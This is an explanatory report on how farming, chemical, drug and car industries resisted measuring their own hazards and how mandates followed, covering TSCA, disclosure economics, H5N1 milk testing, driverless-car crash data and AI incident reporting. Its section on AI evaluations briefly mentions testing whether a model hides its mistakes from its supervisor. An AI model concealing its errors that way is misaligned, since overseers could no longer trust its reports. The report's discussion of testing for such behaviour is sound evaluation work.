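# How industries resist measuring their own hazards, and how measurement becomes mandatory: farming, chemicals, medicines, cars and AI

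## What is measured, who measures it, and what a mandate requires

Hazard measurement is any organised way of finding out how much harm a product or process does or could do, such as a drug trial or a national database of car crashes. The company that makes a product usually has the best access to the evidence, because it runs the laboratory and receives the complaints. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, and companies in many industries have declined to run tests, withheld the results or stopped others from investigating.

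Governments have sometimes responded with a mandate, meaning a legal duty to test, keep records, report to a regulator or publish. In the United States, farming, chemicals, medicines and cars all became subject to such duties after a period of resistance. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face their first such laws.

Measurement takes several forms. Pre-market testing happens before a product goes on sale, as when a drug company tries a new medicine on patients before asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. Surveillance is routine sampling that looks for a hazard whether or not anyone has complained. The *National Milk Testing Strategy* of APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health agency, includes monitoring storage silos at dairy plants for H5N1 bird flu. An incident report describes a particular event that caused harm or broke a safety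 limit. Car makers send such reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, when they receive claims about deaths and injuries. Publishing results lets people outside the company and the regulator check the existing data, though it adds no new data. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* directs readers to a public database of the warnings that chemical companies have sent to the agency.

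Companies generally do their own pre-market testing, while surveillance more often falls to a public agency. Incident reports depend on who is in a position to notice the event, which may be a driver, a nurse or a farm worker. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, but the makers of other cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may therefore report more crashes than a company with worse ones. When CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reporting systems in several sectors, it found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had also missed incidents and had produced data that analysts could not compare.

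### Four duties that a law can impose separately

A mandate can require an industry to look for a hazard, record what it finds, tell a regulator and publish the results. Legislators can impose any of these duties without the others, so saying that an industry "must report" doesn't specify which of them apply.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. Its section 8, *Reporting and retention of information* in the U.S. Code, requires companies to report what they know about hazards but not to investigate them. Under section 8(c), companies must keep records of significant harm that anyone alleges a chemical has caused, for 30 years if the records concern employees' health and for five years otherwise. Section 8(d) directs EPA to make companies hand over health and safety studies that they have carried out or know about. Under section 8(e),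 any company, including a small business, that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must "immediately inform" EPA, which interprets this as within 30 calendar days in most cases.

None of these three clauses requires anyone to run a test. If a company feeds a chemical to rats for two years and finds tumours, it has to tell EPA within a month. A competitor that sells the same chemical but never does the study has nothing to report, and section 8 gives it no reason to do one. A different part of the Act lets EPA demand tests, but *Chemical Regulation*, from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that for decades the agency first had to show that a chemical posed certain risks. In 2009 GAO reported that the Act did not require companies to test the roughly 700 new chemicals they introduced each year, and that they generally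 did not do so voluntarily. Congress amended the Act in 2016.

In its guidance, EPA (2003) tries to limit deliberate ignorance by treating a company as having obtained any information that a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to have. This should cover a laboratory report that a manager leaves unopened, but probably not a study that nobody carried out.

A mandate can also require businesses to let others do the measuring. APHIS's *Federal Order Requiring Additional Testing* (2024) requires dairy farms, milk haulers and processing plants to let the agency or its partners sample raw milk on request. It also requires laboratories to report positive results and owners of infected herds to provide basic information, including where animals have moved.

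Even then, much depends on the test. Dairies in states not yet cleared of the virus can ship cows across state lines after negative tests on milk from no more than 30 animals per shipment. According to the United States Animal Health Association's *Resolution 23* (2026), Texas and Uta​h received cattle from Idaho in May 2026 that had passed this required test, but other cows in the same shipments carried the virus and infected the herds they joined. The association wants to replace the 30-cow test with two tests of milk from the bulk tank, which pools the whole herd's milk. It cites a study of six infected California dairies in which only 12.7% of 220 individual milk samples were positive, all of them from visibly sick cows.

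Regulators may keep the data they collect from the public. In 2026 a California judge allowed the state to keep the names of quarantined dairies secret, reasoning that disease reporting and farm biosecurity outweighed disclosure (AG Information Network of the West, *Judge Upholds Confidentiality of Quarantined California Dairies*, 2026). Car makers do not need to request confidentiality for certain categories of data they submit to NHTSA, because the agency already treats those as confidential, according to its *Compendium for Motor Vehicles*. Data that a company gives a regulator on condition that the public does not see it is usually called confidential business information.

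### Why a count needs a denominator

When a regulator publishes the total number of incident reports, readers can infer little about how dangerous the product is unless they also know how much people used it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, defines the rate of harm as the number of harms observed (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for harm (the denominator). If reported AI harms double in a year, one cannot tell why from the count alone. The systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at detecting failures or more willing to report them, or twice as many people may be using the systems.

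In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the driverless-car crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Removing duplicates reduced the 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and excluding events such as those on private property or with a human driving left 736 crashes. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police.

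IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 89 such crashes for Waymo, Google's sister company, and 10 for Zoox, a smaller competitor. Waymo's count is nearly nine times as high, but the counts alone don't show that its cars are more dangerous.

But Waymo publishes its mileage. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver in the car, over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the resulting rate from the study as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Nobody outside Zoox can calculate the company's rate. Its ten crashes would put it at more than twice the human rate if its cars had covered one million miles, but well below Waymo's rate if they had covered 20 million.

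NHTSA states that companies running driverless cars need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Santoro treats driverless cars as the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not arise, on the mistaken assumption that regulators can see miles as well as crashes.

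The numerator also depends on the reporting threshold, the severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins. Until June 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash. NHTSA then added a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes, which can lower the count without any change in how the cars drive.

Some mandates do require a denominator. Under the early-warning rules for ordinary cars, a manufacturer reports deaths and injuries alongside the number of vehicles it has produced, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. Vehicles produced are a cruder measure than miles driven because they don't account for how much each car is used, but they at least allow a comparison between a popular model and a rare one.

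For AI, the harder problem is deciding what to count. Santoro gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis. The hospital could divide the number of harmed patients by every output the software generates, by every decision in which a doctor responded to a recommendation, or by every patient visit during which the software was running. Each choice gives a different rate for the same injuries.

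### The same ideas applied to AI

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. A tester might check whether a model is able to break into a computer network, or whether it tends to hide its mistakes from the person supervising it. Evaluations are the closest equivalent in AI to pre-market testing, although developers also run them after release. Testers know how many times the model attempted the task, so they have the denominator they need to calculate a rate. Evaluations cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, where people make requests that no tester thought of.

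The term "AI incident" is less settled. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm, or that could have done so but did not (a near miss). They distinguish incidents from flaws that have not yet led to any such event, such as an undiscovered weakness in a model. They also note that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. Without one, two databases can record very different numbers of incidents for the same year and both be correct by their own rules.

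Laws that require AI companies to report incidents or publish safety information often apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. US state laws identify these developers by the computing power used in training and, for some duties, by the company's revenue.

### How the cases were chosen

This report uses farming, chemicals, medicines and cars as its main cases because companies in each resisted measurement in a different way, and because a mandate eventually followed in each. Mandates leave behind statutes, audits and data, which make these industries easier to study. But the selection is biased because it leaves out industries where resistance succeeded, and anyone who studies only industries that ended up regulated will conclude that resistance always fails in the end.

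The bias also affects explanations. Even if a scandal came before the law in all four industries, we could not conclude that scandals produce laws without knowing how many scandals led to no law. Wei and Heim picked nine American industries that already had robust incident-reporting systems. That sample is sensible for learning how to design such a system, but it could not show why these systems come into existence.

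Greenhouse gases from livestock and injuries from guns provide a partial check, since American politicians put off measuring both for decades. The check is only partial because people knew enough about both hazards to fight over them, whereas a hazard that an industry had completely hidden would not appear on any list of cases.

The years in the table mark the law or order that bears most directly on each method of resistance, though some of these industries faced other rules much earlier. From 1938, drug companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine, long before Congress made them post the results of many of their trials. The date for cars marks the TREAD Act, which is the basis of the early-warning rules and became law on 1 November 2000, according to NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

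| Industry | Hazard | Main method of resistance | Main US mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Disease in livestock, such as H5N1 in dairy herds | Keeping testers away from the animals | 2024 |
| Chemicals | Toxic effects on people and the environment | Making the regulator show harm before it could ask for tests | 1976, amended 2016 |
| Medicines | Side effects and drugs that do not work | Publishing the favourable trials and leaving out the rest | 2007 |
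| Cars | Defects that cause deaths and injuries | Holding the warning signs in separate files | 2000 |

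## Why a company may choose not to know

Some economists have argued that nobody needs to force companies to reveal what they know about their products, because buyers will treat silence as bad news. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each present a version of this argument, which economists call unraveling.

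Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell space heaters that look alike. A heater with no fire risk would be worth 100 dollars to a buyer. On average, Alder's heater causes 10 dollars' worth of fire damage, Birch's 40 and Cedar's 70. A fully informed buyer would therefore pay 90 dollars for Alder's, 60 for Birch's and 30 for Cedar's. Each company knows its own figure and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

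If none of the three publishes its figure, buyers pay the average, 60 dollars. Alder can do better by publishing and charging 90. Buyers then know that an unlabelled heater is worth 45 dollars on average, so Birch gains 15 by publishing as well. Buyers can then infer that Cedar's heater is worth 30 dollars, so it sells for that price whether Cedar publishes or not.

Grossman shows that the same thing happens to a monopolist. If a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller labels it "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Milgrom reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it does no good and may do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will give buyers too many irrelevant facts. But Grossman also warns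 that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asks readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

### Where the argument fails

Alder, Birch and Cedar all knew how dangerous their heaters were. Real companies usually have to pay for tests to find out, and some never test. When a company says nothing, buyers cannot tell whether it found a hazard or did not look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

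The heater example shows its effect. Suppose many companies are now split equally among the three levels of risk, and half of them have run a test. Those that find a risk of 10 or 40 dollars publish it. Those that find 70 say nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish them from the half that never tested. Fire damage from the silent companies' heaters averages 47.50 dollars, so an unlabelled heater sells for 52.50 dollars. The most dangerous heaters therefore sell for 22.50 dollars more than they would if buyers knew the risk.

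This hurts the untested companies, whose heaters are worth 60 dollars on average but also sell for 52.50. They would like to prove that they have no bad results to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that they cannot, because a private auditor cannot reliably establish that a company does not know something. A government can come closer, because it can demand documents and question people under oath.

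Milgrom's result also depends on buyers noticing when a seller withholds information. If a buyer has time to take in only a few of the seller's results, the seller reports the most favourable ones, much as drug companies did when they left disappointing trials unpublished.

Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove quality in advance can offer a warranty. Buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. But a warranty only works if both sides can see afterwards whether the product failed. It is easy to see that a car has broken down, but very hard to tell whether a solvent caused a cancer that appeared decades after someone handled it.

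Test results can also affect other companies, which Polinsky and Shavell leave out by assuming that each firm makes a different product. If five companies sell the same chemical and one finds that it causes tumours, all five lose customers. If the result is good, all five benefit but only one has paid for the test, as the legal scholar Wagner (1997) points out in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. Even a clean result can hurt competitors by making buyers wonder about untested goods. Other beef producers faced this threat when the packer Creekstone tried to test all its cattle for mad cow disease, but the US government blocked the testing.

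### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring companies to disclose whatever they find makes testing less attractive to them, even though it is the obvious remedy for silence. Other economists had noticed this effect before Polinsky and Shavell built it into their model. Section 8 of the Toxic Substances Control Act imposes roughly this kind of disclosure rule for chemicals, without requiring anyone to run a test.

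Suppose a heater company must publish the result of any test it runs. If it tests, it will charge 90, 60 or 30 dollars depending on the result, which averages 60. If it does not test, it will also charge 60, because buyers know it is not hiding a bad result. Testing gains the company nothing on average, so it will not pay even a small amount for a test.

If the company may stay silent, a tested heater sells for 90, 60 or 52.50 dollars, depending on the result, which averages 67.50. An untested heater sells for 52.50, so the test is now worth 15 dollars per heater. The company gains partly because it can hide a bad result and partly because buyers have become suspicious of companies that report no result. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a test has some value even when disclosure is compulsory, because a company that knows its risk can choose a better price. But the test is always worth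 less than it would be if the company could stay silent.

Polinsky and Shavell's main result is that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the same companies test under both rules, and social welfare is higher under compulsory disclosure (0.79 against 0.70) because buyers also hear the bad news. In another, most products are of the more harmful type. Compulsory disclosure then lowers the value of a test to 0.175, just under the 0.2 that the cheapest test costs, so nobody tests. Social welfare is slightly higher under voluntary disclosure (0.163 against 0.15) because buyers hear more good news, although companies still keep the bad news to themselves.

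Economists disagree about how far this should count against disclosure laws. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers spend too much on investigating when they are allowed to stay silent, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for them, though buyers might need the right to stay silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, finds that compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. Manufacturers often do, because they know what their products contain.

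The effect can be large when bad news costs a company much more than good news earns it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company sees a 20% chance that its product is harmful (*p* = 0.2). A test costs 2 (*c*). Proof of safety would earn the company 10 (*m*), while public proof of harm would cost it 60 (*K*). If it must disclose the result, its expected gain from testing is:

(1 − *p*)*m* − *pK* − *c* = (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) − 2 = −6

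So it does not test. Now suppose that it may keep a bad result to itself, with a 10% chance that someone later exposes it and it pays a penalty of 100. A bad result then costs it 10 on average instead of 60:

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 100) − 2 = +4

So the company does test. The calculation assumes that the test is always right, that the company cares only about its average profit, and that a company which never tests loses nothing even if its product hurts people. It also assumes that buyers do not penalise silence, which requires enough untested companies that buyers cannot tell whether a silent one is hiding a bad result. If every company tested, unraveling would start again and staying silent would cost companies money.

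With these numbers, the duty to disclose prevents tests on products with a chance of harm between about 11% and 40%. The company tests products below that range with or without the duty, and doesn't test products above it in either case. The duty therefore discourages tests on products that are more likely to be harmful than the ones the company still tests.

Even with more testing, the public may not learn much more. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such products, 200 of them harmful.

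| Rule | Expected gain from testing | Does the company test? | Harmful products the public learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose any result | −6 | No | 0 |
| May stay silent | +4 | Yes | 20 |
| Must test and disclose | −6 | Yes, because the law requires it | 200 |

Heavier penalties for concealment alone do not solve the problem. In this example, a penalty above 300 would make the company stop testing. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers who already have an estimate of their asset's value disclose that estimate less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rise. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation for concealment will pay more to a silent seller.

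Some companies have tested and then hidden what they found. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) reports that A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, commissioned studies, dropped or concealed those with unfavourable results and burned hundreds of documents. A Kansas court cited this conduct when it awarded punitive damages.

Polinsky and Shavell note that the dilemma would disappear if a government could regulate testing perfectly, because it could then safely require disclosure too. In practice, regulators have to decide in advance which tests to demand. The paper cites US rules that made manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattresses for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

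### Liability that rewards ignorance

In the example, an untested company pays nothing when its product hurts someone, but lawsuits could change that. If an untested company paid more than 30 in damages on average for a harmful product, and could avoid those damages by testing and publishing, it would do better to test and publish.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule does not matter under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will receive full compensation, so they do not need to know the risk. The company wants to know the risk because it determines the company's costs. Strict liability thus has much the same effect as Grossman's full warranty. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Careful companies then pay nothing, so they again have an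 incentive to hide bad results.

Both findings depend on the assumption that victims can show what injured them. Wagner argued in 1997 that victims of slow-acting poisons usually cannot. A plaintiff has to prove that the product more likely than not caused the injury, and all courts require some scientific research showing that it can cause harm of that kind. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research. Wagner uses the term "immunity for ignorance" for the protection a manufacturer gains by doing none. The plaintiff then probably has no case, because victims can seldom afford such studies and government laboratories test only a few chemicals a year.

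A company that does test takes a risk. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others reject this defence, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a serious testing programme fell slightly short of the standard. The company then loses its protection, and the plaintiff can use the company's unfavourable results against it.

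Wagner cites a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It found no toxicity information for between 76% and 82% of ordinary industrial chemicals, depending on how much companies produced. The figure was 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, both of which faced much stricter testing rules. These figures suggest that the threat of lawsuits had not led companies to test most chemicals. They do not show that liability law deterred companies from testing, because high costs and a lack of interest from customers would have produced the same gap. Wagner acknowledges that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms.

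The argument also applies much better to some products than to others. A driver whose brakes fail, for example, can show what caused the crash without a two-year animal study. Wagner makes an exception for injuries that appear immediately and for rare diseases with one recognisable cause, because victims can prove causation more easily in both cases.

The 2004 article extends the argument from courts to regulators. A polluter that volunteers evidence of harm is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. A polluter that has no such evidence is harder to regulate, because the Environmental Protection Agency often needs it before it can act.

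Ignorance protects a company only as long as nobody else does the research, and Wagner describes companies attacking outside scientists who do. When researchers studied whether the "Joe Camel" cartoon encouraged teenagers to smoke, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds used subpoenas and public-records requests to seek the names and addresses of children in the study. It also instigated misconduct proceedings against the researchers, but these were dismissed.

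Wagner (2023) returned to the subject in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, drawing particularly on biomedical cases. Wagner argues that companies that control the research on their products can still hold off lawsuits, because plaintiffs need that research even to allege causation. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself. People could then ask a court to order tests without first proving that the chemical had injured anyone.

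### Innocent reasons for not testing

A company with nothing to hide may also decline to test, most simply because tests cost money and customers do not reward them. By 1996, a study of whether a single chemical caused cancer cost 2 to 4 million dollars. Wagner observes that consumers seem to assume most products are safe. If so, proof of safety earns the company nothing. If *m* is zero in the example above, testing loses money under either disclosure rule, however safe the product is.

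Where the risk is low and few people are exposed, skipping the test may be right for society too. Even Wagner, who wants manufacturers to do basic testing, accepts that a chemical might need none if it will reach no more than fifty people over its lifetime.

False positives are a more serious objection. Toxicologists design most screening tests to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and a bad result can damage a product's reputation even if later studies clear it. Suppose the test in the example wrongly flags 10% of safe products and a false alarm costs as much as a real one. The chance of a bad result rises from 20% to 28%, and the expected loss from testing and disclosing nearly doubles, from 6 to 11.6. A company confident in its product could reasonably refuse such a test.

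A good result may not prove much either. If rats eat a substance and develop no tumours, that is weak evidence of what happens when people inhale it. Small risks are especially hard to rule out. According to a calculation Wagner quotes, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a blog post attacking a plan to obtain missing research through lawsuits, argues that a single study of people rarely demonstrates that a product causes a disease.

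Sometimes a company fails to test for hazards without anyone deciding against it. George Eads and Peter Reuter, whom Wagner cites, studied nine companies and found that firms divided design work among so many departments that managers could wrongly assume someone else had checked for hazards. Managers also had reason to favour quick results, since they might have moved to another job before a slow-acting harm appeared.

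Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company skips a test because it fears the result or because it thinks the test is a waste of money. If a government laboratory offers to do the test for free, the company's response should make the reason clearer, because cost cannot explain a refusal. The company might still refuse because it expects false alarms, but if that were its only worry, it should welcome a more accurate test.

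## Farming: keeping testers away from the animals

American dairy farmers received almost exactly this offer in 2024, when H5N1 bird flu appeared in their cattle. The US Department of Agriculture said it had paid for all H5 testing of livestock, whatever the reason (USDA, 2024). From May it also offered to compensate farmers for lost milk. Many still declined to test their herds, according to KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*.

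They could decline because the virus was on their land and inside animals they owned. When a regulator needs the owner's permission to take a sample, its results will be incomplete and misleading. Suppose 100 of a state's 1,000 dairies have the virus, and half of the healthy farms agree to a test but only a tenth of the infected ones do. Officials would test 460 farms, find the virus on ten and conclude that about 2% of dairies have it, when the true figure is 10%. Testing more volunteers does not correct the error if infected farms keep refusing more often than healthy ones.

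### Why farmers refused

The authorities learned of the H5N1 outbreak in dairy cows because farmers came forward. In February 2024, dairy owners in northern Texas noticed that cows had stopped making milk, and they worked with veterinarians to find out why. Researchers identified the virus in less than two months, and the USDA announced the outbreak on 25 March.

Cooperation broke down once state and federal agencies took over. Farmers worried that the government would block their milk sales or make them kill sick cows, as it does with infected poultry. Veterinarians told KFF Health News that they had asked USDA for money and confidentiality rules to protect farmers who agreed to test, and that the department had not responded. USDA said it had worked "swiftly and diligently" and had funded animal-health laboratories from April.

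Farmers also feared losing their buyers. Jamie Jonker of the National Milk Producers Federation said dairy owners thought they could lose their milk market if their farms were officially listed as affected, although Jonker did not know of any farm that had lost its market this way. Rick Naerebout, who runs the Idaho Dairymen's Association, says in Reuters' *State and industry input led US farm agency to relax bird flu* (2024) that there had been "no upside" for a producer in reporting and testing.

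Unlike a chemical company that never studies whether its product causes cancer, many of these farmers knew what was wrong with their cows without testing them. The disease is hard to miss because it cuts a herd's milk production by about 20% and kills 2% to 5% of infected animals. Naerebout says in NOTUS's *Mistrust Between Farmers and the Government Is Jeopardizing Bird Flu Response* that farmers recognised the symptoms and managed the disease without getting a confirmed result, and that the vast majority of cases nationwide went unreported. Owners would have learned little from a test, but the government would have learned that the herd was infected.

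Health officials who wanted to check on farmworkers also depended on the owners. KFF Health News' *Emails Reveal How Health Departments Struggle To Track Human Cases* quotes a July 2024 message from Weld County, Colorado, which listed 38 dairies with infected cows. Officials were trying to monitor the roughly 1,250 workers at 26 of them. Nine other dairies had refused and three had not responded, and the county did not know how many people had been exposed at those 12.

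Some refusals had ordinary causes. Sick cows need care all day, and a worker who tests positive may miss several days, perhaps without pay. Local officials did not push very hard, partly because no farmworker had been seriously ill. "If hundreds of workers had died, we'd be more forceful about monitoring workers," said Jason Chessher, the county's public health director. The monitoring missed infections in eight dairy workers, 7% of those studied in one analysis, who had antibodies against the virus but had not been tested.

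The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, can monitor farmworkers directly only if a state asks it to. Texas did not invite the CDC to do field studies. The state health department was open to the research but could not find a dairy willing to take part, according to a Politico report republished by eDairyNews. Sid Miller, the state's elected Republican agriculture commissioner, called the CDC's plans overreach and said "They need to back off", as Fox News also reported. Democratic state officials shared some of the reservations, according to Hoptown Chronicle's summary of the Politico report.

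### The April order

From 29 April 2024, USDA's first mandate required farmers to test lactating cows only before moving them to another state. The virus had already reached eight states besides Texas. Farms that kept their cows or sold them within the state could still avoid testing.

USDA had considered a stricter rule that would have required testing within three days of travel, according to government records that Reuters obtained. On the morning of 24 April, the day USDA issued the order, its chief veterinarian met the Livestock Marketing Association. In a memo, the association called a 72-hour limit "simply not accomplishable" and suggested 7 to 14 days. Guidance published two days after the order allowed seven. USDA also agreed to a request from state animal-health officials for simpler paperwork for non-lactating cows going to slaughter.

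It is hard to tell how much these changes mattered. A longer window gives a cow more time to catch the virus after a negative test, and two veterinarians and a dairy industry representative told Reuters that the weaker order may have allowed more spread. But the association's concern about logistics was reasonable. Keith Poulsen, director of Wisconsin's veterinary diagnostic laboratory, said testing would ideally happen within 24 hours of travel, but that getting samples from remote farms to a laboratory is difficult.

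### Virus in shop-bought milk

Researchers could buy milk from shops and test it without a farmer's permission. Pasteurisation inactivates the H5N1 virus but leaves fragments of its genetic material that a laboratory can detect. In April 2024 the Food and Drug Administration found such fragments in one in five samples of retail milk (CIDRAP, *1 in 5 US retail milk samples test positive for H5N1*). The survey covered 297 dairy products from 38 states (Food Safety Magazine, 2024).

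*Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* (Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of testing milk bought from shops, one before the April order took full effect and one just after USDA made milk testing compulsory. In Canada, Blais-Savoie, Yim and colleagues (2025) tested shop-bought milk in the same way and did not find the virus, as reported in *Screening of retail milk in Ontario*.

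| Survey | Period | Samples | Share with viral fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration, 38 states | April 2024 | 297 | About 20% |
| Tarbuck and colleagues, shops in 13 states | 13 April to 3 May 2024 | 168 | 36.3% |
| Blais-Savoie and colleagues, Ontario | April and May 2024 | 117 | 0% |
| Tarbuck and colleagues, shops in 25 states | 27 December 2024 to 29 January 2025 | 477 | 6.9% |

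The day before the first American round began, officials had reported only 29 infected herds, fewer than one in a thousand. A dairy plant mixes milk from many farms, so one infected herd can leave traces in many cartons, and finding the virus in 36% of samples does not mean that 36% of herds had it. The sample also leaned towards the worst-hit area. Plants in Texas and Kansas processed 48 of the 168 samples, and 39 of those were positive. Without these two states the share falls to 18%, which is close to the federal figure and still very hard to reconcile with only 29 infected herds.

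Some of the positive milk came from plants in five states that had not reported any infected herds when sampling began. Two of those states, Indiana and Oklahoma, did not report one until November 2026. This doesn't prove that they missed outbreaks for two and a half years, because plants buy milk across state lines. The three positive samples from Oklahoma could have contained milk from Texas or Kansas. The surveys showed that the official count was far too low, but they could not identify the farms missing from it.

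### Testing the milk instead of the cows

On 6 December 2024, more than eight months after announcing the outbreak, USDA ordered farms, hauliers and plants to hand over raw milk on request. Officials had reported 737 infected herds by 8 December, according to Tarbuck and colleagues, and KFF Health News put the total at no fewer than 875 later that month.

USDA issued the order without a new law, because the Animal Health Protection Act already allowed it to detect and control livestock disease. When asked why it had changed its position, APHIS said that several states had successfully screened farms by testing their milk tanks, and that it had needed to assess the resources required. Researchers told KFF that the order should have come months earlier.

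The programme, called the National Milk Testing Strategy, uses milk samples to find infected herds. Each farm stores its milk in a bulk tank until a tanker lorry takes it to a processing plant, where it goes into a silo with milk from other farms. Dairy regulators already collected samples along this route, so the strategy uses the same system. If a silo tests positive, state officials look for the source by testing individual farms' bulk tanks. Once they have confirmed the virus in a herd, its owner must help them work out how the virus arrived and which other farms it may have reached. Those farms must also submit to testing.

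This largely ended farmers' ability to refuse testing. A farmer can turn away a veterinarian but has to ship milk to stay in business. Officials can sample the silo without visiting any farm, and one sample screens many herds at once. When they trace the virus to a particular farm, the order requires its owner to provide milk for testing.

The veto still applied to everything except milk. Milk tests cannot detect infections in cattle that are not being milked, such as calves. The testing program also gave health officials no new right to examine workers. APHIS said it had a process for notifying public health agencies about infected farms, but that the strategy would not change how the government addressed public health.

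In early 2025 the milk tests led officials to Nevada herds with a second type of H5N1, which meant the virus had passed from wild birds to cattle at least twice, according to the Associated Press' *Second type of bird flu detected in U.S. dairy cows* (2025).

Official counts also began to match what researchers found in shops. All 33 positive samples in the second American round came from California plants, and California had reported 225 infected herds in December alone. Tarbuck and colleagues credit the federal orders with improving detection. They are probably right about the orders as a whole, but the December order can't explain much of the improvement. Its first silo tests began in the week of 16 December, less than two weeks before the researchers returned to the shops, and some states had already started testing milk by then. Tarbuck and colleagues also acknowledge that immunity from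 earlier infections may have slowed the virus.

### Looser rules and a missed infection in 2026

USDA relaxed the April order as reported cases fell. Guidance dated 21 January 2026 ended pre-movement tests for cows from states with "Unaffected" status, which a state earns by showing through continuing surveillance that its dairy cattle are free of the virus. By October, 41 states had this status. California did not have it in May, so cows leaving the state still needed a test, according to the California Farm Bureau's *USDA Updates Interstate Movement Requirements for Lactating Dairy Cattle* (2026).

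This time state veterinarians had asked for the change. One of them, Darlene Konkle of Wisconsin, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it would save farmers and USDA money now that the risk was lower (*USDA, Wisconsin Scale Back Avian Flu Testing On Dairy Herds*, 2026). But more than 24,000 people had left USDA since President Trump took office, and Poulsen feared that the cuts to milk sampling had more to do with short staffing than with lower risk.

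The infected Idaho cattle that reached Texas and Utah in May 2026 were still subject to the 30-cow test and passed it, so the looser rules were not the reason they got through. If four cows in a shipment of 200 carry the virus and a veterinarian picks 30 at random, there is about a 52% chance that none of the four will be picked. The test may also miss an infected cow that is picked, since the study of California dairies found the virus only in milk from cows that were already sick.

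Testing the bulk tank is more likely to catch an early infection. The United States Animal Health Association cites a USDA estimate that a bulk-tank sample has a 70% chance of showing the virus in the week before cows develop symptoms. Because a single sample can miss the virus, the association wants two negative samples at least a week apart. On 1 June, Utah officials learned of an infected dairy in Cache County and ordered weekly tests for dairies there. Federal money covered the cost, according to the Utah Department of Agriculture and Food (2026).

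Even with compulsory testing, USDA publishes only state-level or aggregated figures, and California kept the names of its quarantined dairies secret. California Rural Legal Assistance, which represents farmworkers, wanted the names so it could tell workers about their rights and give them protective equipment. The state blacked out the names and locations in the quarantine records it released, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *California Rural Legal Assistance v. California Department of Food and Agriculture*. California Rural Legal Assistance and the First Amendment Coalition sued in November 2025. One of the lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the public had a constitutional right to inspect how officials were doing their jobs.

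The state won, in a ruling reported in July 2026. California's acting state veterinarian had warned the court that farmers might stop reporting sick animals if the state published their names, the AG Information Network of the West reported. This argument was strongest in early 2024, when officials depended on farmers to report the disease. It is weaker now that farmers must hand over milk on request, although a farmer who calls promptly can still alert the state before the next scheduled sample. The court also had less reason to worry about the farms named in these records, because California had quarantined more than 750 of its little over 1,000 dairies and had since lifted all the restrictions.

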